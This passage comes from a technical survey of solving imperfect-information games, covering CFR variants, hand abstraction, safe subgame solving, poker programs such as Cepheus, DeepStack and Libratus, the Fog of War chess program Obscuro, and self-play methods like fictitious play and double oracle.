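In the second round, player 1 never checks the queen, so never has to choose between calling and folding after a check. CFR still updates the regrets for that choice, adding −1/3 to the regret for folding. If the weights included the probabilities of player 1's own moves, CFR would stop learning about that choice, even though the value of checking depends on how player 1 responds to a bet.

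The average strategy does take the player's own moves into account, because it is an average of sequence weights. Player 1 checks the queen with probability 1/2, 0 and 1/4 in the first three rounds, and then calls with probability 1/2, 1 and 1. The average probability of calling is therefore

(1/2 × 1/2 + 0 × 1 + 1/4 × 1) / (1/2 + 0 + 1/4) = 2/3.

### Sampling

Visiting the whole tree in every round is impractical in large games. Zinkevich and colleagues drew one set of cards at random per round and updated only the situations that were possible with those cards. In their largest poker game, each round visited 18,496 of the 1.65 trillion states. After 200 million rounds, which took less than two days, the program had visited each state about twice on average, but its strategy could be exploited for less than 13 thousandths of a small bet per hand within that game. After two billion rounds,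 this fell to 2.2 thousandths.

Marc Lanctot and colleagues generalised the idea in 2009 as Monte Carlo CFR. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes its two main forms. External sampling tries every action of the player it is updating but only one action for the opponent and for chance. Outcome sampling follows a single path through the game and divides each payoff by the probability of sampling that path. The payoff from a path with a 1% chance of being sampled is therefore multiplied by 100. This weighting keeps the estimates correct on average but makes them very noisy.

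### Abstraction

The game with 1.65 trillion states was an abstraction of limit hold'em, which has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states by the same count. Zinkevich and colleagues kept all the betting but merged similar hands, which they sorted by the average square of their final chance of winning. Squaring separates hands that have the same average chance of winning but differ in how much that chance varies. A hand that always ends with a 50% chance scores 0.25, while one that is equally likely to end as a certain win or a certain loss scores 0.5.

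They divided the starting hands into ten equal groups, divided each group into ten after the next cards, and so on through all four betting rounds. This reduced 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets to 57 million. They also solved coarser versions, and each finer one did better in matches of full hold'em. Amounts are in thousandths of a small bet per hand:

| Groups per betting round | States, in billions | Exploitability within the abstraction | Winnings against the five-group program |
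|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.45 | 3.4 | – |
| 6 | 27.7 | 3.1 | 5 |
| 8 | 276 | 2.7 | 13 |
| 10 | 1,646 | 2.2 | 20 |

The third column does not measure safety in the real game, where opponents can use differences that the abstraction ignores. The safest program that Johanson and colleagues measured in full limit hold'em was exploitable for 135 in the same units.

A finer abstraction can even produce a more exploitable strategy, as Kevin Waugh and colleagues found with Leduc hold'em in 2009. The small game from the discussion of purification shows how. Up earns player 1 two points against Left, zero against Middle and −10 against Right, while Down earns 0, 1 and −1. The table shows what happens as the abstraction includes more of player 2's actions:

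| Player 2's actions in the abstraction | Player 1's solution | Worst average in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | Always Down | −1 |
| Left and Middle | Up 1/3, Down 2/3 | −4 |
| All three | Always Down | −1 |

Adding Left gives player 1 a reason to play Up sometimes, and Up is disastrous against Right. This can't happen if the abstraction restricts only player 1. The solution is then the safest strategy that player 1's abstraction allows, and a finer abstraction allows all the same strategies and more. But the program then has to compute with the opponent's full set of situations, which takes far more memory.

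Merging also forces a choice between treating similar hands as identical and treating them as separate. Suppose the first three shared cards include the jack and queen of spades. If the king of spades comes next, a player with the ace and ten of spades has a royal flush, but one with the ace and nine of spades has only an ordinary flush. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* avoids this choice by building each hand's strategy as a weighted mixture of a few shared strategies, so similar hands can have similar but not identical mixtures. In poker experiments with equal memory, this reduced exploitability faster than several ways of merging hands, including the one used for Libratus, a no-limit hold'em program.

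### Faster updates

Most later versions of CFR change how the program accumulates regrets or uses them to choose the next strategy. In the table below, *R* is an action's previous total regret, *r* is its regret from the latest round, *R*′ is its new total, and *t* is the number of the latest round.

| Method | New total *R*′ | Next strategy is proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| CFR | *R* + *r* | max(*R*′, 0) |
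| CFR+ | max(*R* + *r*, 0) | *R*′ |
| Discounted CFR | *cR* + *r* | max(*R*′, 0) |
| Predictive CFR+ | max(*R* + *r*, 0) | max(*R*′ + *r*, 0) |

CFR+, which the software developer Oskari Tammelin introduced in 2014, never lets a regret total fall below zero. In the Kuhn poker example, folding the queen has a total of −5/12 after two rounds. If folding then became the better choice by 1/12 a round, ordinary CFR would start folding after six rounds and CFR+ after one. CFR+ also weights round *t* by *t* when averaging the strategies, so the poor strategies of the early rounds matter less.

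Discounted CFR, which Brown and Sandholm introduced in 2019, gradually reduces the weight of old regrets. In round *t*, its usual settings halve negative totals and multiply positive ones by (*t* − 1)^1.5 / ((*t* − 1)^1.5 + 1), which quickly approaches 1. Round *t* has a weight of *t*² in the average strategy. Predictive CFR+ uses the last round's regrets as a prediction of the next round's, and adds them a second time when choosing a strategy. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, describe it as the fastest version of CFR in most applications.

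CFR+ also updates the players in turn, so player 2 responds to the strategy player 1 has just computed. This roughly doubles the work per round but typically reduces the remaining error by a factor of ten to a hundred. The usual explanation is that seeing player 1's new strategy works like a perfect prediction. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, tested this by giving a predictive method the same information. The method differed only in discarding the information after one round instead of adding it to the regret totals. On a family of two-by-two games, its error was 5 to 154 times as large as with alternating updates. Three other common explanations also failed on a set of 47 games, so the speed-up remains largely unexplained.

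Language models can now design variants of CFR. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program's code and the system keeps the versions that score best. Starting from CFR+, AlphaEvolve produced a new algorithm. In a comparison with seven existing methods, the new algorithm had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 small games after 1,000 rounds.

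The researchers then removed parts of the algorithm and found that three mattered: predicting regrets, forgetting negative regrets almost immediately, and leaving the first 500 rounds out of the average. Including those rounds made exploitability roughly a hundred times as high on games that AlphaEvolve had not trained on. A simplified version with only these three parts did slightly better than the original on those games, but about six times worse on the training games. The 500-round delay is half the length of the test runs, so it may need adjusting for shorter or longer runs.

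### Solving limit hold'em

*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) announced the first solution of an imperfect-information game that people play competitively. The program, Cepheus, used CFR+ on the full two-player game, without merging hands that differ strategically. The computation took 68 days on 4,800 processors, or about 900 years on a single core. Compression reduced the memory required from 262 tebibytes to 10.9.

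Kim and Sandholm explain that one part of Cepheus handled the first two betting rounds and sent other machines the probability of reaching each later situation. Those machines updated the rest of the game and sent back its values.

The resulting strategy is exploitable for 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The researchers call the game "essentially" solved because this is too little to detect in a lifetime. In University of Alberta's *poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015), Bowling imagines a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Zinkevich and colleagues estimated that confirming an edge of 10 thousandths with 95% confidence takes over a million hands. An edge about a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many, so even this opponent could not be 95% sure of being ahead.

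The solution also proved that the dealer has an advantage, as players had long believed, and showed that the best strategy plays some weak hands surprisingly often.

### Neural networks instead of tables

Cepheus stored a separate regret total for every action in every situation. Deep CFR, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a neural network to estimate these totals from sampled games, so it can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. A second network learns the average strategy. Later versions, DREAM and ESCHER, add a network that estimates the value of each history, which makes the samples less noisy.

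Counterfactual regrets are hard for networks to learn because they are multiplied by the opponent's probability of reaching a situation, which can be tiny after a long sequence of moves. The regrets therefore differ by many orders of magnitude. Xu and colleagues leave out this probability and estimate how much better an action is once the situation has arisen. They also train each round's network on the previous network's totals plus the new regrets, so they can use the discounting and the zero floor of newer CFR variants.

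They tested two versions of their program on flop hold'em, a shortened form of Texas hold'em, against five opponents that followed fixed rules. The two versions won an average of 11.6 and 11.3 chips per game, while DREAM lost 2.0 and a version of Deep CFR lost 7.8. These opponents did not search for weaknesses, so the results do not show how exploitable the programs are. The section on self-play learning compares neural versions of CFR with simpler training methods.

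### Graphics processors

Graphics processors are fast when they perform the same operation on many numbers at once, but CFR usually works through an irregular tree one point at a time. Kim and Sandholm rewrote CFR as a series of matrix operations, each handling a whole level of the tree. They compared their program with OpenSpiel, a widely used research library from Google DeepMind that runs on ordinary processors.

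On a version of Battleship with 52 million points in its tree, the new program was about 4,100 times faster than OpenSpiel's C++ code and up to 27,000 times faster than the Python code. But it was 360 times slower than the C++ code on Kuhn poker and about half as fast on Leduc, because starting each operation on a graphics processor takes longer than the arithmetic in such small games.

OpenSpiel is an undemanding comparison, since it was written to be readable and to support many games. *GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports that Kim and Sandholm's program is still slower than the best software for ordinary processors. The tree and the order of operations never change between rounds, so Li and Huang's program, also called GPU-CFR, works them out once, records a complete round, and replays the recording with new numbers.

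On eight games, GPU-CFR was 30 to 80 times faster than Kim and Sandholm's program on the same graphics processor. On the four largest, it was 14 to 258 times faster than LiteEFG, one of the fastest open-source programs for ordinary processors. Much of the gain comes from the prepared representation of the game. Even on an ordinary processor, GPU-CFR was 2 to 51 times faster than Kim and Sandholm's program on a graphics processor.

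GPU-CFR completes about 2,500 rounds a second on a late stage of no-limit hold'em with 83,040 information sets. This speed is most useful for solving parts of a game during play, which the next section covers. Much larger games still can't be solved this way because the whole tree has to fit in memory. At about 570 bytes per point, 80 gigabytes can hold a tree with roughly 140 million points, while limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁷.

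## Searching during play

Most games people play are too large to solve in full beforehand, so a program that prepares its whole strategy in advance has to simplify the game. In no-limit hold'em, programs used to reduce about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to an abstraction with about 10¹⁴. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that four such programs, including leading entries from the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, would each lose more than three big blinds per hand to an opponent who knew their strategies. That is more than four times what they would lose by always folding.

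A program can do better by computing part of its strategy during play. It starts with a blueprint for the whole game, then solves the rest of the game in more detail from the current situation, which is called subgame solving. Chess programs do much the same when they search, but with hidden information the new solution can be worse than the blueprint it replaces.

### How re-solving can backfire

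In the coin game, player 1 sees a coin and either sells it or plays on. Selling earns player 1 0.5 if the coin is heads and loses 0.5 if it is tails. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses the side for one unit. Brown and Sandholm also let player 2 forfeit, which gives player 1 one unit and is never a good idea. They then suppose a poor blueprint in which player 1 plays on with three quarters of heads and half of tails, while player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits otherwise. A player 1 who responds optimally to this blueprint sells heads, plays on with tails and averages 0.5 a game.

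Suppose player 2 re-solves the guess, assuming that both players have followed the blueprint so far. Under the blueprint, player 1 plays more often when the coin shows heads than when it shows tails. After seeing player 1 play, player 2 therefore assigns heads a probability of 3/5 and always guesses heads. But player 1 can then sell for 0.5 when the coin shows heads and play for 1 when it shows tails, averaging 0.75. Player 2 is now more exploitable than under the blueprint.

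Brown and Sandholm call this method unsafe subgame solving. It wrongly treats player 1's earlier behaviour as fixed, when player 1 could change it in response to player 2's new strategy.

### Guaranteeing the opponent's alternatives

*Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2014) presented the first method that avoids this problem. For each private situation the opponent could be in when the subgame starts, the program records the opponent's alternative value, which is how much a best response to the program's old strategy would earn from there. If the new strategy holds the opponent to at most this value in every such situation, exploitability cannot rise, because the opponent's earlier moves only determine which situations they reach, and none of those situations has become more valuable to them.

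To find such a strategy, the program solves a modified game:

1. Chance picks one of the histories that could start the subgame. The probabilities include chance's and the program's own earlier moves but leave out the opponent's, as in CFR.
2. The opponent sees what they would see in the real game, and either takes the alternative value, which ends the game, or enters the subgame.
3. If the opponent enters, play continues under the normal rules.
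4. The program solves this game and uses its own half of the solution in the real one.

The program could repeat its old strategy, so an equilibrium of the modified game never gives the opponent more than the alternative value. The opponent therefore can't get more than that value by entering the subgame.

In the coin game, playing against the blueprint earns player 1 an average of 0 with heads and 1/2 with tails, so these are the alternative values. If player 2 stops forfeiting and guesses heads with probability *q*, playing is worth 1 − 2*q* with heads and 2*q* − 1 with tails. To keep both from exceeding their alternative values, *q* must be between 1/2 and 3/4, so player 2 can't guess heads every time.

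The method is safe, but it isn't guaranteed to improve on the blueprint, because the blueprint is also a solution, even with the value it gives up. Burch and colleagues wanted to save memory by letting a program discard its strategy for a subgame, keep the alternative values, and later rebuild a strategy that is at least as good.

Later methods look for improvements. Maxmargin, which Matej Moravčík and colleagues introduced in 2016, pushes the opponent as far below the alternative values as it can, judged by the situation with the smallest reduction. Brown and Sandholm's Reach method also considers what the opponent gave up to get to the subgame. With heads, player 1 could have sold for 0.5 instead of making a play worth 0. Player 2 can therefore let the value of playing heads rise to 0.5 without making it better than selling, and concentrate on defending against tails. Applying these rules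 to the coin game gives:

| Method | Player 2 guesses heads | Player 1's best average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2, and forfeits 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe solving | Always | 0.75 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | 0.375 |
| Reach with Maxmargin | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Equilibrium | 1/4 | 0 |

If the opponent's choice can lead to several subgames, the program has to divide this allowance among them. Otherwise, the combined concessions could make the opponent's mistake profitable.

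Brown and Sandholm tested the methods on a shortened form of no-limit hold'em. Their blueprints merged about 1.3 million information sets for each betting sequence into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups. The table shows exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
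| Burch and colleagues' method | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Maxmargin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Reach with Maxmargin | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 |
| Reach with estimated values | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

Unsafe solving did well with the two coarser blueprints but made the finest one almost ten times as exploitable. The method in the last row replaces the alternative values with estimates of what the opponent would earn if both sides played well. Bad estimates can do harm, so this method no longer guarantees a result at least as good as the blueprint. But values are often easier to estimate than strategies. In one test, an abstraction 0.02% the size of the full game gave the first player a strategy that could lose 112 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The second player's advantage, estimated from the same abstraction, was 35 thousandths, close to the true 37.

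Subgame solving also helps with bets that the blueprint leaves out. Older programs treated a $101 bet as if it were $100. With nested subgame solving, a program adds the actual bet to the game, computes a response to it, and repeats the process whenever the opponent makes another bet that the blueprint lacks. Libratus, the program that Brown and Sandholm built for no-limit hold'em, relied on these techniques.

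### Stopping before the end of the game

Early in a poker hand, too much of the game remains for a program to solve it to the end within a few seconds. The program has to stop its search partway and estimate the value of the positions it has reached. A single number per position isn't enough, because a position's value depends on what the players believe about each other's cards.

DeepStack, a no-limit hold'em program from the University of Alberta and Czech universities, uses a neural network to which it gives those beliefs, as the probability of every hand for each player, along with the pot size and the shared cards. The network returns a value for every hand that either player might hold. CFR changes the players' strategies in every round, and the probabilities change with them, so DeepStack has to run the network again each time for every position where the search stops.

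To train the network, Moravčík and colleagues generated 10 million random situations after the fourth shared card and solved each one. They then used that network to help solve a million situations after the third shared card, and trained a second network on those.

Between moves, DeepStack keeps only two lists: the probability that it would have reached this point with each hand, and an alternative value for each of the opponent's hands. It updates them as follows:

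- After its own move, it adjusts its probabilities with Bayes' rule and takes the opponent's values from the solution it has just computed.
- After a new shared card, it removes impossible hands and uses the values it computed for that card.
- After the opponent's move, it changes nothing.

DeepStack therefore doesn't need a model of how the opponent chooses bets, and it never has to convert an unusual bet into one from an abstraction.

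If the network's error is below *ε* and each search runs *T* rounds of CFR, DeepStack's exploitability is less than *k*₁*ε* + *k*₂/√*T*, where *k*₁ and *k*₂ depend on the game. This guarantee holds only if the search includes every possible bet, which leaves up to 10¹⁷ decision points even when looking just four actions ahead. To play at normal speed, DeepStack searches only folding, calling, going all-in and two or three other bets, so the guarantee no longer applies. The smaller search has about ten million decision points, and DeepStack can solve it in under five seconds on one graphics card.

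Brown and Sandholm, working with Brandon Amos, found a way to stop early without using beliefs as input. Where the search stops, the opponent chooses among several prepared strategies for the rest of the game. This repairs the one-move search in the version of rock-paper-scissors where scissors doubles the stakes. Suppose the opponent can continue with always rock, always paper or always scissors, without seeing player 1's choice. Player 1's payoffs are then:

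| Player 1 | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Always choosing rock now loses to paper. Only the equilibrium mix of 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors averages zero in all three columns, so the search finds it. In a large game, a few prepared strategies can't represent everything the opponent might do, but they can be enough for strong play. A program using this method on very modest hardware beat two earlier top poker programs, and Pluribus later used the same idea.

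ReBeL, which Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues introduced in 2020, and *Student of Games* both use public belief states, which DeepStack's network also takes as input. Both learn their values through self-play, so they train on situations that arise in their own games instead of random ones. To keep the search safe, ReBeL stops CFR at a random round and uses that round's strategies and beliefs, so an opponent cannot predict which ones it will use. The safety guarantee holds only if ReBeL uses the same search algorithm in training and in play. Student of Games instead protects the opponent's alternative values, as DeepStack does.

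Student of Games also builds its search tree gradually, alternating between running CFR on the current tree and adding positions where play seems most likely to go. In chess and Go, players have no private information, so the beliefs are certain and the same algorithm works. The program played chess and Go strongly, beat the best openly available no-limit hold'em program, and beat the previous best program at Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a mostly hidden player around London.

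### DeepStack and Libratus against professionals

DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries between 7 November and 12 December 2016. Over 44,852 hands, it won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Professionals consider 50 a sizable margin. A statistical correction for luck lowered the estimate to 486, which is still more than 20 standard deviations above zero.

Moravčík and colleagues asked each professional to play 3,000 hands, but only 11 finished. DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin and led the other by an estimated 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Only the top three finishers received prizes, so players who fell behind had reason to gamble or give up. The result is strong evidence that DeepStack was better than this group, but DeepStack's margin might have been smaller against more motivated opponents.

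The test that had beaten older programs by over 3,000 lost to DeepStack by more than 350 and found no weakness in it. However, the test chooses each move as if nobody will bet again afterward, so it can miss weaknesses that take a longer plan to exploit.

From 11 to 30 January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four professionals who specialised in the two-player game, winning an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. In 2015 Claudico, an earlier program from the same university, had lost to a team of professionals by 91 thousandths per hand. Libratus's margin was smaller than DeepStack's, but its opponents were specialists, so the margins do not show which program was stronger. DeepStack searched before every move, while Libratus followed a blueprint early in each hand and searched later on.

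Libratus used a supercomputer during play, but the solver in *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li and Huang, 2026) runs on a single desktop machine. It divides each round of CFR into seven stages and spreads the work over five processor threads, while a graphics processor evaluates the positions where the search stops. Once the first shared cards are on the table, each CFR round takes 47 to 54 milliseconds, which is 3.3 to 3.4 times as fast as with one thread and allows about 100 rounds in five seconds.

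On a small subgame at the end of a hand, the solver's strategy was about one-seventh as exploitable as the one PokerRL, an open-source solver, found in the same time. Li and Huang did not test their solver in matches, so the experiments do not measure how much the extra speed improves play.

### Why the cost grows with hidden information

The largest search tree in Li and Huang's tests has only 853 points that an onlooker could tell apart. But after three shared cards, one player can have any of 1,176 hands and the other any of 1,081, so the tree contains 853 × 1,176 × 1,081 histories, or about 1.08 billion.

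A program can't shrink the tree by searching only the deals that include its actual hand. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) gives the example of a player with two kings. If the search covered only deals in which the player has those kings, it would treat the opponent as if the opponent knew about them. The program also couldn't work out how convincing a bluff would be without considering the other hands it might hold.

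Standard subgame solving therefore starts from the whole common-knowledge set. This is practical for the 1.6 million pairs of hands in two-player hold'em, but not for the much larger sets in Fog of War chess and Stratego. Ataraxos avoids this problem by applying one extra learning update to the current decision, as the next section explains.

Zhang and Sandholm proposed knowledge-limited subgame solving, which searches without the whole common-knowledge set. It keeps only the histories that, as far as the program can tell, the opponent might consider possible. In their matching-pennies game with a hidden number, if player 1 knows that the number is 4 or 5, the search keeps only those two and the neighbouring 3 and 6, which player 2 might consider possible. The original version fixes player 1's strategy for 3 and 6, which player 1 knows are wrong, and recalculates it only for 4 and 5.

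The shortcut can make a strategy much worse. Suppose player 1 privately sees a random number from 1 to 100 before an ordinary game of matching pennies, which player 2 wins if the pennies match. Player 1's blueprint shows heads 52% of the time whatever the number, so player 2 can win an average of 0.04 per game by always showing heads. When the number is 17, player 1 re-solves only the strategy for 17. Always showing tails with that number improves the overall strategy by lowering the frequency of heads from 52% to 51.48%. But the same reasoning applies to every number, so player 1 always shows tails, and player 2 can win every game.

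Zhang and Sandholm found three ways to recover some safety:

- The program can add each solution to its blueprint but use it only in later games.
- It can restrict the situations in which it re-solves, so that its corrections don't add up.
- If the blueprint is already an exact equilibrium, re-solving everywhere gives a strategy that no equilibrium strategy of the opponent can beat. An opponent who wants to exploit it has to take risks too.

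They also tested the unprotected method on deliberately weakened blueprints for small games. It reduced exploitability in all nine tests on practical games, for example from 0.181 to 0.125 in Liar's Dice. It increased exploitability only in a 100-number version of their matching-pennies game, from 0.0013 to 0.0098. Their Fog of War chess program, which used the method, lost 9–1 to the top-rated human in 2021.

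### Obscuro

Obscuro, its successor, keeps a list of every position that fits what it has seen, along with the search tree from its previous move. On each turn it goes through five steps:

1. It samples positions. If the old tree contains fewer than 256 of the currently possible positions, Obscuro adds random ones from the list. It cautiously assumes that the opponent can see the whole board in these new positions.
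2. It builds a knowledge-limited subgame, in which the opponent can take an alternative value instead of playing on. These values come from the previous search, since no blueprint for the whole game exists.
3. It computes an approximate equilibrium with predictive CFR+.
4. It adds positions to the tree while CFR continues to run, until time is nearly up.
5. It chooses a move, with limited randomness.

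Unlike the 2021 version of the subgame, Obscuro's version lets it also recalculate its own strategy in positions that it knows are not the real one but that the opponent might think are. Obscuro can therefore plan longer bluffs. This change also fixes the problem in the example with 100 numbers, because player 1 would then adjust the strategy for all the numbers together.

Obscuro extends the tree by letting one player explore while the other follows the current strategy, and it swaps their roles after each addition. The exploring player sometimes tries moves that the current strategy already uses, and sometimes favours moves that look good or whose value is still uncertain. Positions that neither player would try to reach don't affect the equilibrium, so Obscuro can leave them out. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* proves that growing the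 tree this way approaches an equilibrium of any finite two-player zero-sum game if the search runs for long enough.

The chess engine Stockfish scores the new positions as if both players could see the whole board. When the search first reaches a new information set, Obscuro starts with the move Stockfish rates best, because starting with random moves would make the position look much worse than it is.

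When Obscuro has five seconds a move, its final search tree contains about 1.07 million histories on average and extends nearly 11 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. Obscuro played its human opponents on a desktop computer with six processor cores.

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* reports three main results:

- Against the 2021 program, Obscuro scored 85.1% over 1,000 games, with 834 wins, 33 draws and 133 losses.
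- Against people rated between 1450 and 2006 on chess.com, it won 97 of 100 games. The researchers had excluded another 17, for reasons such as disconnections and opponents who lost on purpose.
- Against the top-ranked player in August 2024, it won 16 games and lost four (*p* = 0.012). The games took place over two days, so the player could study the first ten overnight.

The researchers also matched Obscuro against versions of itself with one part changed:

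| Change to the other version | Games | Full Obscuro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Scores positions only by material and visible squares | 1,000 | 81.9% |
| No limit on randomness | 1,000 | 70.2% |
| Keeps its strategy fixed in positions it knows are wrong | 1,000 | 58.0% |
| Both players explore when the tree grows | 10,000 | 53.3% |
| Gives equal weight to all the opponent's possible situations | 10,000 | 53.3% |

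Stockfish's evaluation made the biggest difference, but even the version with the crude evaluation scored 55.0% against the 2021 program, which used Stockfish, so better search accounts for much of the improvement. Doubling the thinking time helped less at longer time limits. The program scored 56.4% with 1/8 of a second against itself with 1/16, and 52.3% with 16 seconds against itself with 8.

The main theoretical objection is that discarding so many histories is not guaranteed to be safe. The opponent's best move may depend on a position that Obscuro has deleted, and the new strategy could then be worse than the one it replaces. Zhang and Sandholm accept that their method has no worst-case guarantee, but they argue that Obscuro needs some form of subgame solving because it has no complete strategy to fall back on, and that no other method based on game theory is practical at this scale.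 They also expect re-solving to help most when the old strategy is poor, and Obscuro's is poor deep in the search tree because it rests on very little calculation there.

Weiming Liu and colleagues published a safe version of knowledge-limited solving in 2023, but it keeps the new strategy close to the old one and drops the positions that Obscuro needs for long bluffs. The match results support Zhang and Sandholm's choice as a way to win games. They are weaker evidence about exploitability, since 20 games gave even the top-ranked player little opportunity to find and use a systematic weakness.

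### Searching without the rules

All these programs need the rules of the game to build a search tree. Kubíček and Lisý's program, LAMIR, learns a model of the game instead. It trains on complete games, including the hidden information, and learns to predict the legal moves, the rewards, when the game ends, and what each player will know after a pair of moves. During play, it searches with this model, using only the information a player would have.

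LAMIR also learns to merge similar information sets, so that each player has at most a fixed number in any public situation. This keeps the search small even when the common-knowledge set is huge. The program looks a short distance ahead, lets both players choose among several continuation strategies, and solves the resulting game with CFR+.

The researchers tested LAMIR on Goofspiel, a game in which both players secretly bid numbered cards for a series of prizes. In their version, players don't see the opponent's bids. LAMIR's opponent was Regularized Nash Dynamics (RNaD), the self-play method behind the Stratego program DeepNash, which had trained on the same number of games but did not search. LAMIR's win rate depended on how it decided which information sets were similar:

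| Cards per player | Merged by legal moves | Merged by learned strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.5% | 61.6% |
| 13 | 60.7% | 58.3% |
| 15 | 80.5% | 61.8% |

Search helped in every case, even though some decisions in these games involve more than 10¹⁸ possible states. But the win rates were measured against only one type of opponent, and the games are too large for exploitability to be computed. In a five-card version, where Kubíček and Lisý could compute it, LAMIR was less exploitable than RNaD as long as LAMIR could keep enough information sets separate.

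LAMIR does not model chance events, so it is unsuitable for poker. Merging information sets can also make a player forget things they once knew. CFR still converges in Goofspiel when this happens, but it is not guaranteed to in Stratego or Fog of War chess.

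## Learning by self-play

Like CFR, the programs in this section learn by playing against themselves, but they use reinforcement learning instead of keeping regret totals. They play complete games and shift probability towards the actions that did better than expected. A neural network stores the strategy, so they can also play in situations they have never met.

This approach mastered chess and Go. With hidden information, its simplest version fails even in rock-paper-scissors.

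### Why naive self-play goes in circles

Suppose a program playing rock-paper-scissors always learns the best response to its latest version. If it starts with rock, it learns paper, then scissors, then rock again, and every version loses every throw to the next. Rudolph and colleagues point out that some reinforcement learning methods can't escape this problem because they learn only deterministic strategies.

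Smaller steps don't solve the problem either. Suppose the program throws rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each. In each round it multiplies the probability of every throw by *e*^*q*, where *q* is that throw's average payoff against the current strategy, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.40 |
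| 5 | 9% | 74% | 17% | 0.64 |
| 10 | 9% | 5% | 86% | 0.80 |

The program drifts away from equilibrium because the product of its three probabilities gets smaller in every round, while the equilibrium has the largest possible product, 1/27. Multiplying each probability by its *e*^*q* leaves the product unchanged, since the three payoffs add up to zero. But the probabilities then add up to more than 1, because *e*^*q* is greater than 1 + *q* and the strategy's average payoff against itself is zero. Rescaling them to add up to 1 therefore reduces the product.

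With infinitely small steps, the product would stay constant and the program would circle the equilibrium forever. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proved that a broad family of learning methods behaves this way in zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action. From almost any starting point, the strategies keep returning arbitrarily close to where they began.

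The average strategy over time still approaches an equilibrium, as it does in CFR. But a neural network normally stores only the latest strategy, so a program that uses the average must store or learn it separately.

### Learning from past strategies

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. Julia Robinson proved the same year that the players' averages approach an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game.

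In fictitious play, the players' average strategies may approach equilibrium slowly. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) describes a case of rock-paper-scissors in which both players make one throw five times in a row, then the throw that beats it six times, then the next seven times, and so on. After *n* of these runs, about *n*²/2 rounds have passed, and the totals for rock, paper and scissors differ by at most roughly *n*. The error in the average therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√*t* after *t* rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

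In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play is at least this fast in every zero-sum game. Wang disproved this in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) with a ten-action game in which halving the error takes about eight times as many rounds. Abernethy and colleagues then showed that fictitious play can be arbitrarily slow. For every whole number *k* ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (*k* + 1)² − 5 actions in which the error shrinks only as *t*^(−1/*k*). When *k* = 8, the game has 76 actions, and halving the error takes 256 times as many rounds. They developed the construction with ChatGPT and Gemini, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

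Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016). NFSP uses two neural networks. One learns a best response through reinforcement learning, and the other learns the program's average strategy by imitating its past best responses. In Leduc hold'em, NFSP approached an equilibrium while common reinforcement learning methods diverged. But learning the average slows convergence further. *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (2019) reports that ordinary fictitious play took 200 iterations to converge in matching pennies, while NFSP took more than 3,000, and more than 10,000 in rock-paper-scissors.

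Double oracle, from 2003, uses past strategies more selectively. It keeps a list of strategies for each player, finds an equilibrium of the small game in which players can choose only from their lists, and adds to each list a best response to that equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, if both lists start with only rock, the method adds paper, then scissors. The equilibrium of the small game is then to play all three equally often, and no strategy does better against it.

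Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, found games in which double oracle's strategy lists grow very long. In one, both players pick a whole number up to some limit. The higher number wins one point, or two if it is higher by exactly one. In equilibrium, both players pick the highest number allowed. But if the highest number on the lists is 7, the best response is 8, because winning by exactly one earns the extra point. Double oracle therefore raises the highest number by only one at each step. If the players enter their numbers as 20 binary digits, the game has few states, but the method takes hundreds of thousands of steps from a random start.

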